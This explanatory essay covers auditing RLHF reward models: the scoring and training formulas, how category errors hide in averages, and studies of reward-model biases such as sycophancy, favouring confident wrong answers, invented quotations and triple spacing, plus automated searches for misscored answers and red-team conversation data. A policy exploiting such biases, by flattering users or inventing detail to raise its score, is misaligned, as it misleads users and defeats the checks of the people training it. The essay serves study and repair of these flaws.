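# Using reward model errors to diagnose model blind spots, and the limits of such audits

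## Reward models, their errors and how they are audited

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict which answers people prefer. Developers use reward models to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Human labellers could not read all of these answers, so the reward model is used instead. If it scores a bad kind of answer too high, the language model may learn to write more answers of that kind. Auditing a reward model means testing it on answers whose relative quality the auditor already knows and looking for kinds of prompt or answer for which the scores are wrong.

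The policy is the language model that developers train to earn high scores from the reward model. A completion is a language model's answer to a prompt. The proxy reward is the score the reward model gives a completion, and the true reward is the score the completion deserves by the standard the developers intend. Developers use a reward model because nobody can compute the true reward directly. Every audit therefore relies on an approximation of the true reward, usually labels from people or from other language models.

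The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; latest version November 2026) describes RLHF as one stage in a longer training process. Another stage trains the model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Reward models are used for qualities that no program can check, such as style and subtler human preferences.

### Learning a score from pairs of answers

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Second, they sample pairs of completions from it, ask labellers which is better, and fit a reward model to the choices. Third, they train the language model to get higher scores from the reward model. They ask for comparisons because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write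 an ideal one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe ChatGPT later followed, the reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert. Labellers ranked four to nine completions for each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

The reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number, the score. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open-weight reward models and found that they differ along several dimensions of human value, and that they inherit these differences from the language models they started as. An error in the scores may therefore come from the original language model rather than from the preference data.

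To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt x and completions A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it gives the probability that a labeller picks A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the formula gives a 69% probability that the labeller picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible by minimising the average loss, −log P(chosen beats rejected), over all pairs. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeller picked A and 1.17 if the labeller picked B.

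The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing, and a score of 1.2 has no meaning in isolation. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the ideal policy. This matters for auditing because preference data do not determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another.

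### Training the policy against the score

A policy trained for nothing but a high score tends to drift into strange text that the reward model happens to rate well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the language model as it stood before this phase. They look for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a completion that π writes to the prompt x, π₀ is the reference policy, and E is an average over prompts and completions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: for each completion that π writes, take the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under π than under π₀, then average. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty partly by the limits of the reward model, which is accurate only on the sort of text it has met, and partly by the need to keep the policy from collapsing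 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's probability for each completion by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible completions, so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert gives the derivation line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π₀) − r/β. Adding and subtracting log Z(x) turns this average into the KL divergence between π and the distribution described above, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is reached when π equals that distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as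 a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it.

A reward model error can make a bad completion much more common. In an invented example, the reference policy writes a certain bad completion once in a hundred attempts, and the reward model wrongly scores it one point above every alternative. The ideal policy then writes it about 7% of the time at β = 0.5, about 36% at β = 0.25, and more than 99% at β = 0.1. If the completion had started at one in a million, it would end at about seven in a million at β = 0.5 and 2% at β = 0.1. Real training approaches the ideal policy in small steps and can stop well short of it, so a given run may not reach these rates.

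The size of the scores matters here as well as their order. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by that constant. So two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still lead to different policies.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N completions for a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward model score.

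### Ranking accuracy, and what an average hides

Most audits report ranking accuracy, the share of labelled answer pairs in which the reward model scores the better answer higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses more than two answers per prompt, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of the domains, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model succeeds if it scores the right one highest. Random guessing would therefore succeed 25% of the time. The method for deciding which answer is right varies by domain. For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a small program checks each answer. For factuality, two language models judge each answer separately, and the benchmark keeps only the answers on which they agree. Audits count a disagreement with labels like these as an error, though the labels themselves can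 be wrong.

A single accuracy figure says little about any particular kind of case. Take a test set with 950 common pairs, of which a reward model ranks 94% correctly, and 50 pairs about some rare kind of harm, on which it does no better than a coin toss. It gets 893 and 25 right, 918 out of 1,000, and its overall accuracy is 91.8%. Perfect performance on the rare pairs would have given 94.3%, and getting every one of them wrong would have given 89.3%. The whole range from flawless to hopeless on the rare harm moves the headline figure by five points. (Similar arithmetic operates in training, where rare pairs contribute little to the total loss.)

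A category error is an error rate, or a bias in the scores, that is markedly worse on one kind of prompt or answer than on others. The 50% here is an example, and published results contain many more. In Malik and colleagues' table, the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B averages 76.5, but it scores 96.4 on safety and 41.9 on precise instructions. The average also hides how it differs from Claude Opus 4, which they tested as a judge of answers. Claude Opus 4 has the same average and the same 41.9 on precise instructions, but it scores 89.5 on safety and 82.7 on factuality, where INF-ORM scores 74.1.

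Malik and colleagues weight all domains equally, whatever their size, which keeps a small domain's score from being lost in the average. In the invented example, this would give 72% instead of 91.8%. But equal weighting protects only the categories that the designers separated, and a broad category such as "safety" can itself hide a weak spot. In the safety results of *RewardBench* (2024), the benchmark's predecessor, one model averaged 89.7. It scored 93 or more on four subsets but 62.5 on the fifth, a set of prompts that a responsible model should decline to answer.

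Some audits examine scores instead of counting wrong rankings. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, compared the average harmlessness scores of conversations about different kinds of risk. Bradley–Terry training does not fix the level of scores across different prompts, so a gap between two averages is not enough on its own to show an error. Other audits test whether some feature of an answer raises its score when it should not. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases related to length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, despite earlier work on all three.

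### Whose blind spot, and on which answers

The term "blind spot" has a fairly exact meaning in research on image classifiers. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) defines it as a coherent set of images on which a model performs significantly worse than on the rest, where "coherent" means that the images are united by a concept people can understand. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a classifier that reaches 86.6% accuracy on tennis rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. Coherence is essential to the definition because a random set of misclassified images also has a high error rate but doesn't help predict which other images the model will misclassify.

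*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) applies the term "blind spot" to reward models, while other writers apply it to the language models that people use. Either model can have a blind spot that the other lacks. Suppose a user asks for a private person's home address. The reward model has a blind spot if it systematically scores answers that supply such addresses above answers that decline, and the policy has one if it systematically supplies them. A policy that almost never supplied addresses before training may go on declining, because it has few occasions to earn the mistaken reward. The policy can also have a blind spot when the reward model scores these answers correctly, because those scores can't change its behavior if no prompt of this kind appears in training. A blind spot in the reward model is therefore evidence about the policy, but the strength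 of that evidence depends on what happens during training.

Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two distributions of prompts and completions. The audit distribution is the one on which an auditor tests the reward model. The policy-induced distribution comes from the policy's answers to the training prompts, and it shifts as the policy changes. In *RewardBench 2*, the completions come from 20 language models and from human writers, whereas during training the reward model scores only one policy's completions. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading when the benchmark's prompts and answers differ substantially from those in training.

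Suppose that no answer in an audit is longer than 500 words, and that the reward model's scores rise with length. Training then pushes the policy towards longer answers, and soon most of the answers the reward model scores are longer than any in the audit. An auditor can narrow this gap by testing the reward model on completions from the reference policy. Given the same prompts, these completions have the same distribution as the policy's at the start of training, but not necessarily at the end.

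Researchers therefore disagree about how much the errors found in an audit matter. Harandizadeh and colleagues treat a marked difference between categories of harm as revealing a blind spot that may show up as a weakness in the language models people use. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose and test candidate biases, because they think audits must search beyond the categories auditors already know. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, hold that an error's importance depends only on what the policy would write, so the same wrong score can damage one training run and barely affect another.

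## The case for reading category errors as blind spots

Harandizadeh and colleagues read category errors as blind spots. The argument for this reading is that the policy learns from the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores harmful answers of some kind almost as high as harmless ones, training will do little to make those answers rarer.

The formula for the ideal policy makes this more precise. For two completions A and B to the same prompt, the term Z(x) cancels and leaves

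π*(A | x) / π*(B | x) = [π₀(A | x) / π₀(B | x)] · exp([r(x, A) − r(x, B)] / β)

Training changes the odds between two answers only through the gap between their scores. Suppose that a reference policy complies with 10% of harmful requests and declines the rest, and that β is 0.5. If the reward model scores declining 2 points above complying on requests about violence, the ideal policy complies with 0.2% of them. If the gap is only 0.2 points on requests for private information, the ideal policy still complies with 6.9%. The reward model's ranking accuracy in this example is 100% in both categories, but it is too lenient about private information, so the policy complies with more of those harmful requests.

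The main practical attraction of this view is that an auditor can look for such errors before anyone trains a policy. Testing a policy for a rare harm means getting it to produce the harmful answer, which may take many attempts or a kind of prompt that nobody on the test team thinks of. A reward model scores any text, so the auditor can write a harmful answer and a refusal by hand and compare their scores, even if no language model would currently write either. Besides RLHF and best-of-N sampling, Fein and colleagues mention using reward models to filter training data and to search automatically for prompts that make a model misbehave, so a single error can affect several uses. Knowing the category also helps the developer fix the error, for example by collecting more comparisons of that kind.

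An audit of the reward model alone cannot show that the policy sometimes writes such answers, or that no other part of training corrects the error.

### Information hazards in a 2024 study

Harandizadeh and colleagues looked for a category that a reward model scored leniently. They could not run the model, which Anthropic had trained for harmlessness, because only its scores were published. These scores came with 38,961 red-team conversations, in which crowdworkers tried to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. The reward model scored each of the assistant's turns in light of everything before it, and the dataset gives the lowest score in each conversation. A higher score means a less harmful answer. The workers also rated the success of their own attacks from 0 to 4.

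Harandizadeh and colleagues first had to sort the conversations by kind of harm. Crowdworkers had tagged only 742 of them, or 1.9%, so the researchers used BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar meanings. It produced 38 topics covering 27,596 conversations and left the other 11,365 as outliers. The researchers then matched the topics by hand to the five risk areas of Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 benchmark of 939 prompts that a responsible language model should decline. The results agreed well with the crowdworkers' tags for malicious uses, discriminatory and hateful content, and information hazards, which are risks from private or safety-critical information. Agreement was poor for misinformation and for harms from chatting itself, such as emotional dependence, and the researchers dropped both areas.

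They then compared average harmlessness scores among the attacks that workers had given the top rating. They left out the rest because some assistants in the dataset gave safer answers than others, and they thought this would matter less once an attack had succeeded. There were 309 such attacks for information hazards, 3,498 for malicious uses and 2,128 for discrimination. Information hazards had the highest average, meaning the reward model scored them as least harmful, but that average was also the least certain because there were so few attacks.

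To go beyond the published scores, the researchers trained a regression model to imitate the reward model. It predicts a conversation's harmlessness score from a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the conversation's meaning. They trained one version on the whole dataset and another on the 24,017 conversations in the three remaining categories. Both versions then predicted scores for 667 Do-Not-Answer prompts from the same categories, and both gave information hazards the highest mean and median scores.

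In late September 2023 the researchers also put the 667 prompts to five language models: GPT-4, ChatGPT, LLaMA-2, ChatGLM2 and Vicuna. A classifier sorted the responses into six types. The models mostly refused or rebutted the prompts about malicious uses and discrimination. On the 248 prompts about information hazards, GPT-4 gave some form of "don't know" 77% of the time and refused 20.6%. ChatGPT's figures were almost the same. Harandizadeh and colleagues ask whether the models would have answered if they'd had the information. In a third experiment on three of the models, safeguards failed most often on information hazards.

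These results are consistent with a blind spot that passed from the reward model to the policies, but each step has another possible explanation. First, the reward model's scores may have been right. Giving out a phone number is usually less harmful than explaining how to make a bomb, so a reward model that scores it as less harmful need not be mistaken. For training, a reward model is too lenient if the gap between its scores for complying with and declining the same request is too small. The study does not measure that gap, because it compares successful attacks in one category with those in another.

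The information hazards category was also narrower than its name. All 1,713 of its conversations came from a single topic, which BERTopic had built around terms such as "home address" and "phone number", so the finding is about requests for people's contact details. A topic on hacking and passwords, with 626 conversations, was placed under malicious uses instead.

The regression is weaker evidence than it appears, because it was trained on failed attacks as well as successful ones, and failed attacks tend to have higher harmlessness scores. Workers gave the top rating to 18% of their attacks in the information hazards category, compared with 28% for malicious uses and 21% for discrimination. A regression model trained on such data could learn that conversations about addresses usually end in a refusal. It would then predict a high score for any request for an address, even if the reward model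 gives very low scores to answers that supply one.

When a language model answers "don't know", that is often true. One Do-Not-Answer prompt asks for the passport number of the user's step-brother, which a chatbot cannot know. The benchmark counts a response as harmful only if it follows the instruction, and by that standard GPT-4 and ChatGPT were safe on at least 97% of these prompts. Anthropic's reward model was also not used to train any of the five models. Meta had used the same red-team data in LLaMA-2's safety training, but Vicuna had no reinforcement learning. The reward model's scores and the policies' behaviour are therefore correlated across separate systems, and a shared shortage of privacy examples in their training data could also produce that correlation.

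### Measuring which features raise the score

A better test would compare answers to the same prompt. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) does this with a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 answer pairs, in which people chose the more helpful or more harmless answer. It uses two small reward models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. The earlier model learned from three datasets on answering questions, summarising and following instructions. The later one learned from those and the Anthropic pairs, so comparing the two suggests what the Anthropic pairs added.

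The method begins with a list of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness are the target features, the values that the data should teach. The other 17 are spoiler features, which a reward model may come to reward or penalise by accident. They include eloquence, a positive tone and breaches of privacy. GPT-4 Turbo marked every text as having or lacking each feature. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the reward model's scores:

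score = α + Σ β(f) · t(f) + error

Here t(f) is 1 if the text has feature f and 0 otherwise. Each pair has its own constant α, which accounts for the prompt's effect on the score. The coefficient β(f) is the feature imprint, the number of points that feature f adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier reward model to 2.09 in the later one. This is a substantial change in the intended direction, given that the later model's scores run from −8.5 to 6.2. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The later model also penalised breaches of privacy, which had one of the larger imprints. This seems to conflict with the idea that training on Anthropic's preference data makes reward models lenient about privacy, although the reward model here is a different one, and Revel and colleagues estimate a single imprint of harmlessness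 for all kinds of harm instead of comparing them. An auditor could estimate that imprint separately for privacy, violence and so on, which would come close to measuring leniency directly.

The next measure, alignment resistance, is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that people rejected. It was 43% for the earlier model and 26% for the later one. Revel and colleagues break the pairs down by what happened between the two models, where "right" means that the scores match the human choice:

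| Earlier model | Later model | Share of all pairs | GPT-4 Turbo's agreement with the human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 26% | 74% |
| Right | Right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 18% | 34% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | 47% |

The 26% resistance is the sum of the last two rows. The first row has the same number by coincidence. The abstract links the figure to the parts of the dataset where language models disagreed with the human choices, but the paper's definition and results show that it is a share of all pairs.

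Some of the 26% may reflect wrong human labels, so the figure does not measure the size of a blind spot. The later reward model was trained on these pairs and still did not reproduce the human choices, which suggests that some of the choices are hard to reconcile with the others. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. On the pairs that both reward models got wrong, its judgment matched the human choice only 34% of the time. Misrankings were also more common when the rejected answer was eloquent or harmless and when the chosen one was sexually explicit or manipulative. Revel and colleagues conclude that the reward model may sometimes be right where the label is wrong. However, two language models could share a mistake, and the researchers report that some feature labels change when a different model assigns them.

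The last measure, robustness, tests more directly for an unwanted influence on the score. A small language model rewrote a random 1% of the pairs, changing their tone but not their meaning, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. Agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in how positive the text sounded had a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the chosen answer less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 12 or 13%. The effect is small, but noisy labels cannot explain it, since the labels were the same before and after rewriting.

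### Errors in newer reward models

SEAL's reward models have only 435 million parameters, and larger ones trained on cleaner data might not make such errors. Fein and colleagues tested one OpenAssistant model of this kind alongside four recent reward models that score near the top of *RewardBench 2*. Most of their questions had known answers, which removes much of the doubt about the labels.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a correct answer padded to about 480 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The OpenAssistant model did much better when the correct answer was long. Several of the newer models did worse when it was long, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above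 a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

Hedging had a larger effect. When the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, the opposite of what a developer who cares about honesty would want. The position of an answer in a list of options also made a difference of between 2 and 28%.

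To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Ideally, the reward model would never favour the user's wrong answer. The best model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, did so 24% of the time. AllenAI-Llama-8B, also a recent model, did so 58% of the time, little better than the OpenAssistant model's 63%. Scores also varied slightly with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

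These results help the case in one respect by showing that strong reward models still make systematic errors that can be described in understandable terms, and that an auditor can find them with fairly simple tests. But length, hedging and flattery are features of answers to all sorts of prompts, whereas the original worry was about rare kinds of harm. Fein and colleagues also say they did not examine how far language models learn these biases during RLHF. They propose a repair for some of the biases, but whether such repairs hold up is a separate question.

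Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, come closer to the original worry. They tested 27 reward models, five of them in depth, on social bias, safety and morality. For safety they used 1,183 synthetic prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and counted how often the reward model scored the safe answer higher:

| Reward model | Discrimination | Information hazards | Malicious use | Societal risks | System risks |
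|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 90.2% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 76.4% | 90.5% | 81.8% | 88.1% | 84.0% |
| INF-ORM-70B | 81.4% | 94.2% | 88.6% | 91.8% | 82.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 84.5% | 92.3% | 88.2% | 89.3% | 83.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 76.4% | 92.0% | 88.2% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Accuracy differs by category, but not in the way the 2024 study would suggest. All five reward models are most accurate on information hazards, and four are least accurate on discrimination. The gap between the two categories runs from 8 to 16 points. This does not refute Harandizadeh and colleagues, who studied another reward model and compared average scores instead of rankings. A reward model can rank responses well and still be lenient, as the two categories with 100% accuracy showed. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a category error in one reward model will appear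 in another.

The results on stereotypes are another case of a broad category hiding a weak spot. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave the reward models a sentence about a person, followed by a continuation that either fits a stereotype or contradicts it. Skywork-8B scored the stereotype higher in 51% of 2,123 pairs, but this figure is close to 50% only because opposite biases cancel out. Converted to percentages, its results by type of stereotype are 64% for gender, 58% for occupation, 43% for race and 40% for religion. All eight of the reward models that score above 84 on the original *RewardBench* lean towards gender stereotypes, and seven of the eight lean away from racial and religious ones. The religion figures are less certain because they rest on only 78 pairs. Across the models tested, higher benchmark scores went with less racial and religious stereotyping but not with less gender stereotyping,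 so choosing a reward model by its benchmark score would not protect a developer against gender bias.

The paper's first version, *Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, May 2026), tested seven reward models, most of them older. Most of the seven scored stereotypes higher overall, and some also did so for race and religion. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) likewise found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes and that they match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Prompting the models to adopt a group's preferences was not enough to fix this.

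Errors are harder to define for stereotypes than for arithmetic, and a reward model can also go too far in avoiding stereotypes. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data meant to remove biases, leans strongly against racial and religious stereotypes. When pairs set a stereotype against an irrelevant sentence, such as one about a bruised knee after a remark about a professor, it scored the irrelevant sentence higher 69% of the time. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developers want the score to measure.

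The same study also shows that a test's wording can create an apparent blind spot. On a set of short everyday moral judgements, INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest *RewardBench* score of the reward models tested, scored the acceptable action above the unacceptable one in only 39% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. The test had presented each action as a reply to the question of whether an action is morally acceptable, which is an unnatural exchange. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez instead asked for a description of an acceptable action and kept the same pairs, accuracy rose to 99.6%. An auditor who used only the first wording would have reported a severe moral blind spot that was almost entirely a product of the test. The stereotype results depended less on wording. Changing it altered between 13 and 23% of individual decisions and reversed the overall direction for two of the five reward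 models, but the separate leanings on gender, occupation and race kept their direction wherever they had been clearly different from zero.

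## The case for searching without a list of categories

Most of the audits described so far began with a list of categories to test. Harandizadeh and colleagues took their risk areas from an existing benchmark, Revel and colleagues chose 19 features, and Fein and colleagues tested biases that earlier work had described. A list limits what an audit can find. If nobody suspects that a reward model scores odd spacing between words too highly, nobody tests for it, and the audit misses it.

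A longer list would help only partly. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model's errors depend on its architecture and training method as well as on the preference data, so a list made for one reward model may not suit another. Their search found a weakness with multilingual text in a reward model built on Qwen 2.5, but not in one built on Mistral 7B. The alternative is to generate hypotheses from the scores of the reward model being audited.

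*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fairly directly compares explanations picked from a fixed list with explanations written freely. The list comes from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), which rewrites answers along 15 attributes chosen in advance. For each of 300 pairs of answers scored by a reward model, GPT-4o gave three explanations for the difference in score, either picking them from the list or writing its own. A second language model then added the named feature to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed if the first score rose and the second fell. Across three reward models, explanations from the list passed 19 to 23% of the time and freely written ones 35 to 38%. Training a smaller model on the results of such tests raised the rate to between 38 and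 48%, so more than half of the explanations still failed.

### How the search works

Wang and colleagues look for attributes, features of an answer that a short phrase can describe, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". They call an attribute a bias if the reward model tends to prefer answers with it and a judge tends to prefer answers without it. They use a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge in place of people.

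The search runs separately for each of 20 topics, such as requests for a how-to guide to an everyday task. For each topic, a language model invents situations and writes prompts for them. Six open-weight language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.

Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, with their scores, and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. The researchers do not mention reward model biases in the instructions, because the language model might then repeat biases it had read about in training. They also invert the scores, so that the answers the reward model rated highest appear to have the lowest scores, and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common. This encourages the language model to propose attributes that sound like faults. The researchers merge similar proposals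 and start with up to 64 candidates.

At this stage a candidate is only a guess, since high-scoring answers may share many features. To test it, the researchers build counterfactual pairs: two answers to the same prompt that differ, as nearly as possible, only in the attribute. A language model rewrites an existing answer to add the attribute, with instructions to leave everything else alone, including any mistakes. If y₁ is the answer with attribute A and y₀ the answer without it, the reward model's bias strength is

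R(A) = E[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀)]

This is the average number of points that adding the attribute gains. The judge only picks a winner, so its measure is a win rate:

J(A) = E[j(x, y₁, y₀)]

Here j is 1 if the judge prefers the answer with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. Both averages run over prompts and pairs. The attribute counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the subtraction removes anything the prompt adds to the score.

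The researchers then discard candidates with a weak R(A) or a high J(A). From the rest, they keep the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. A language model writes four variations on each of these, and the cycle repeats. After five rounds of testing, ten candidates remain for each topic.

The researchers validate candidates on prompts held back from the search, using rewriters from three companies. Each candidate must meet both conditions by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for the number of candidates tested. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything they do not consider undesirable, and test the rest on another set of unseen prompts.

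Wang and colleagues also tested whether the repeated rounds improved the results. They compared five rounds, three rounds and a single round of guesses, using 320 candidates in total for each. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, but they ran each version only once, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

### What the search found in Skywork-V2-8B

The researchers applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, then ranked first on *RewardBench 2*, and found 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. In the final test, ten of these were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The figures below are averages over the three rewriters.

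| Topic of the prompts | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotes a named official or agency without a citation | 1.21 | 0.13 |
| The model's consciousness | Explains technical terms in parentheses | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| The model's consciousness | Claims to learn continuously | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Political opinions | Opens by claiming to be objective and unbiased | 1.27 | 0.39 |
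| Political opinions | Puts triple spaces between words | 1.16 | 0.02 |
| Conspiracy theories | Calls vigilance responsible scepticism | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggests a mental health professional if the topic is distressing | 2.82 | 0.21 |
| Conspiracy theories | Encourages the user to gather evidence | 1.21 | 0.33 |
| Unethical behaviour | Adds a checklist for reporting the behaviour to the platform or police | 1.47 | 0.20 |
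| Unethical behaviour | Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.19 | 0.34 |

To give an idea of scale, a gap of 1.16 points corresponds to a 76% predicted preference in the Bradley–Terry formula.

Triple spacing is the best argument for searching without a list, because it is hard to imagine anyone listing it in advance. The search that found it began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers, which led to the candidate "contains minor spelling or typographical errors". The reward model penalised such errors (−0.40) and penalised the next variation, doubled words, even more (−0.76). The variation after that, extra spacing between words, scored 0.91, and from there the search reached triple spaces. Testing only the original candidate would have shown that the reward model sensibly penalises typing errors, and would have missed triple spacing.

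The effect also depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues tested triple spacing on all 20 topics, it raised scores by 2.37 points on prompts about conspiracy theories and lowered them by 3.68 on requests for workplace emails. It was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. The effect averages 0.07 points across the 20 topics, so an audit that pooled them would have found almost no effect.

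The effect of list formatting also depends on the prompt. On 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets, putting an answer in list form changed its score by 0.02 points on average, which is indistinguishable from zero. On 64 how-to prompts, it added 2.30 points. The preference appears only for some prompts and is not necessarily an error, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide.

The search may also find only a narrow case of a broader attribute. On questions about plausible but invented events, the search found that the reward model favoured answers with an uncited quotation from an official. In one pair, the original answer said that it could not provide information about a newspaper's articles, and the rewrite added a denial from an editor called Jane Doe. From this, Wang and colleagues guessed that the reward model favoured invented detail in general, and they wrote that attribute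 by hand. Its bias strength was 2.52, twice that of the quotations, and the judge preferred the answers with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

### Searching for wrongly scored answers

Pathmanathan and Huang search for individual answers instead of descriptions. Their method, REFORM, uses the reward model's own scores to guide a language model towards answers that the reward model misjudges, then adds those answers to the reward model's training data. A failure is useful only if the answer is clearly good or clearly bad and the score contradicts this.

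To produce good answers with low scores, the method starts from a language model already trained on the preference data, whose likely continuations should be good. The language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step the method picks, from the most probable next tokens, one that gives the text so far a low reward, while also taking fluency into account. To produce bad answers with high scores, the method trains a language model on reversed preferences and picks tokens that give a high reward. Neither procedure needs a description of what might be wrong with the reward model.

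They tried this on two datasets about harmlessness and helpfulness, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and BeaverTails from Peking University. They generated variants for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work suggested that such pairs strongly influence training. They kept the variants that reversed the reward model's ranking, added them to the training data with correct labels, and trained a reward model from scratch. This increased the Anthropic set only from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, while RRM, a rival method that augments the data from within the dataset, used 340,296.

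Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with random edits and the attribute-based method of Jiang and colleagues as ways to find failures. REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores, but the baselines were about as good at finding bad answers with high scores. The results therefore support using the reward model's own scores to find only the first kind of failure.

Pathmanathan and Huang measured the gain from retraining by padding test answers or capitalising, repeating or misspelling harmful words, then recording how far the reward model's ranking accuracy fell. They report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45%, although the retrained reward model did slightly worse on capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8 to 67.0% on BeaverTails. Training the existing reward model further on the new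 examples alone was much worse, lowering accuracy on BeaverTails to 51.5%.

The four alterations are themselves a fixed list, so these gains do not show that the retrained reward model resists errors nobody has thought of. REFORM also does not explain the errors it finds, as its developers acknowledge, so someone still has to work out what the examples have in common. Some examples can also be strange. For a prompt asking what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank, the reward model gives 0.7 to an answer that suggests dirt or cat litter and −3.6 to a refusal in badly garbled English. The method counts this as an error because refusing is harmless, but a person might well prefer the prank answer.

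He and colleagues used explanations to repair reward models. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six suspected biases, including padding, prestigious-sounding language and restating the user's own details. Several are refinements of biases that were already known. They then retrained the reward model on pairs in which the worse answer displayed one of these features. Its score on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same quantity of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing the biases. A newer Skywork reward model rose from 76.9 to 78.0 with the targeted data and to 77.6 with the ordinary data.

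### The judge, the rewrites and the prompts

Wang and colleagues rely on one language model to judge what is undesirable. They expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases they report are plainly bad. Their argument is convincing for triple spacing, where the judge preferred the altered answer 2% of the time, but less convincing for attributes with win rates near 40%.

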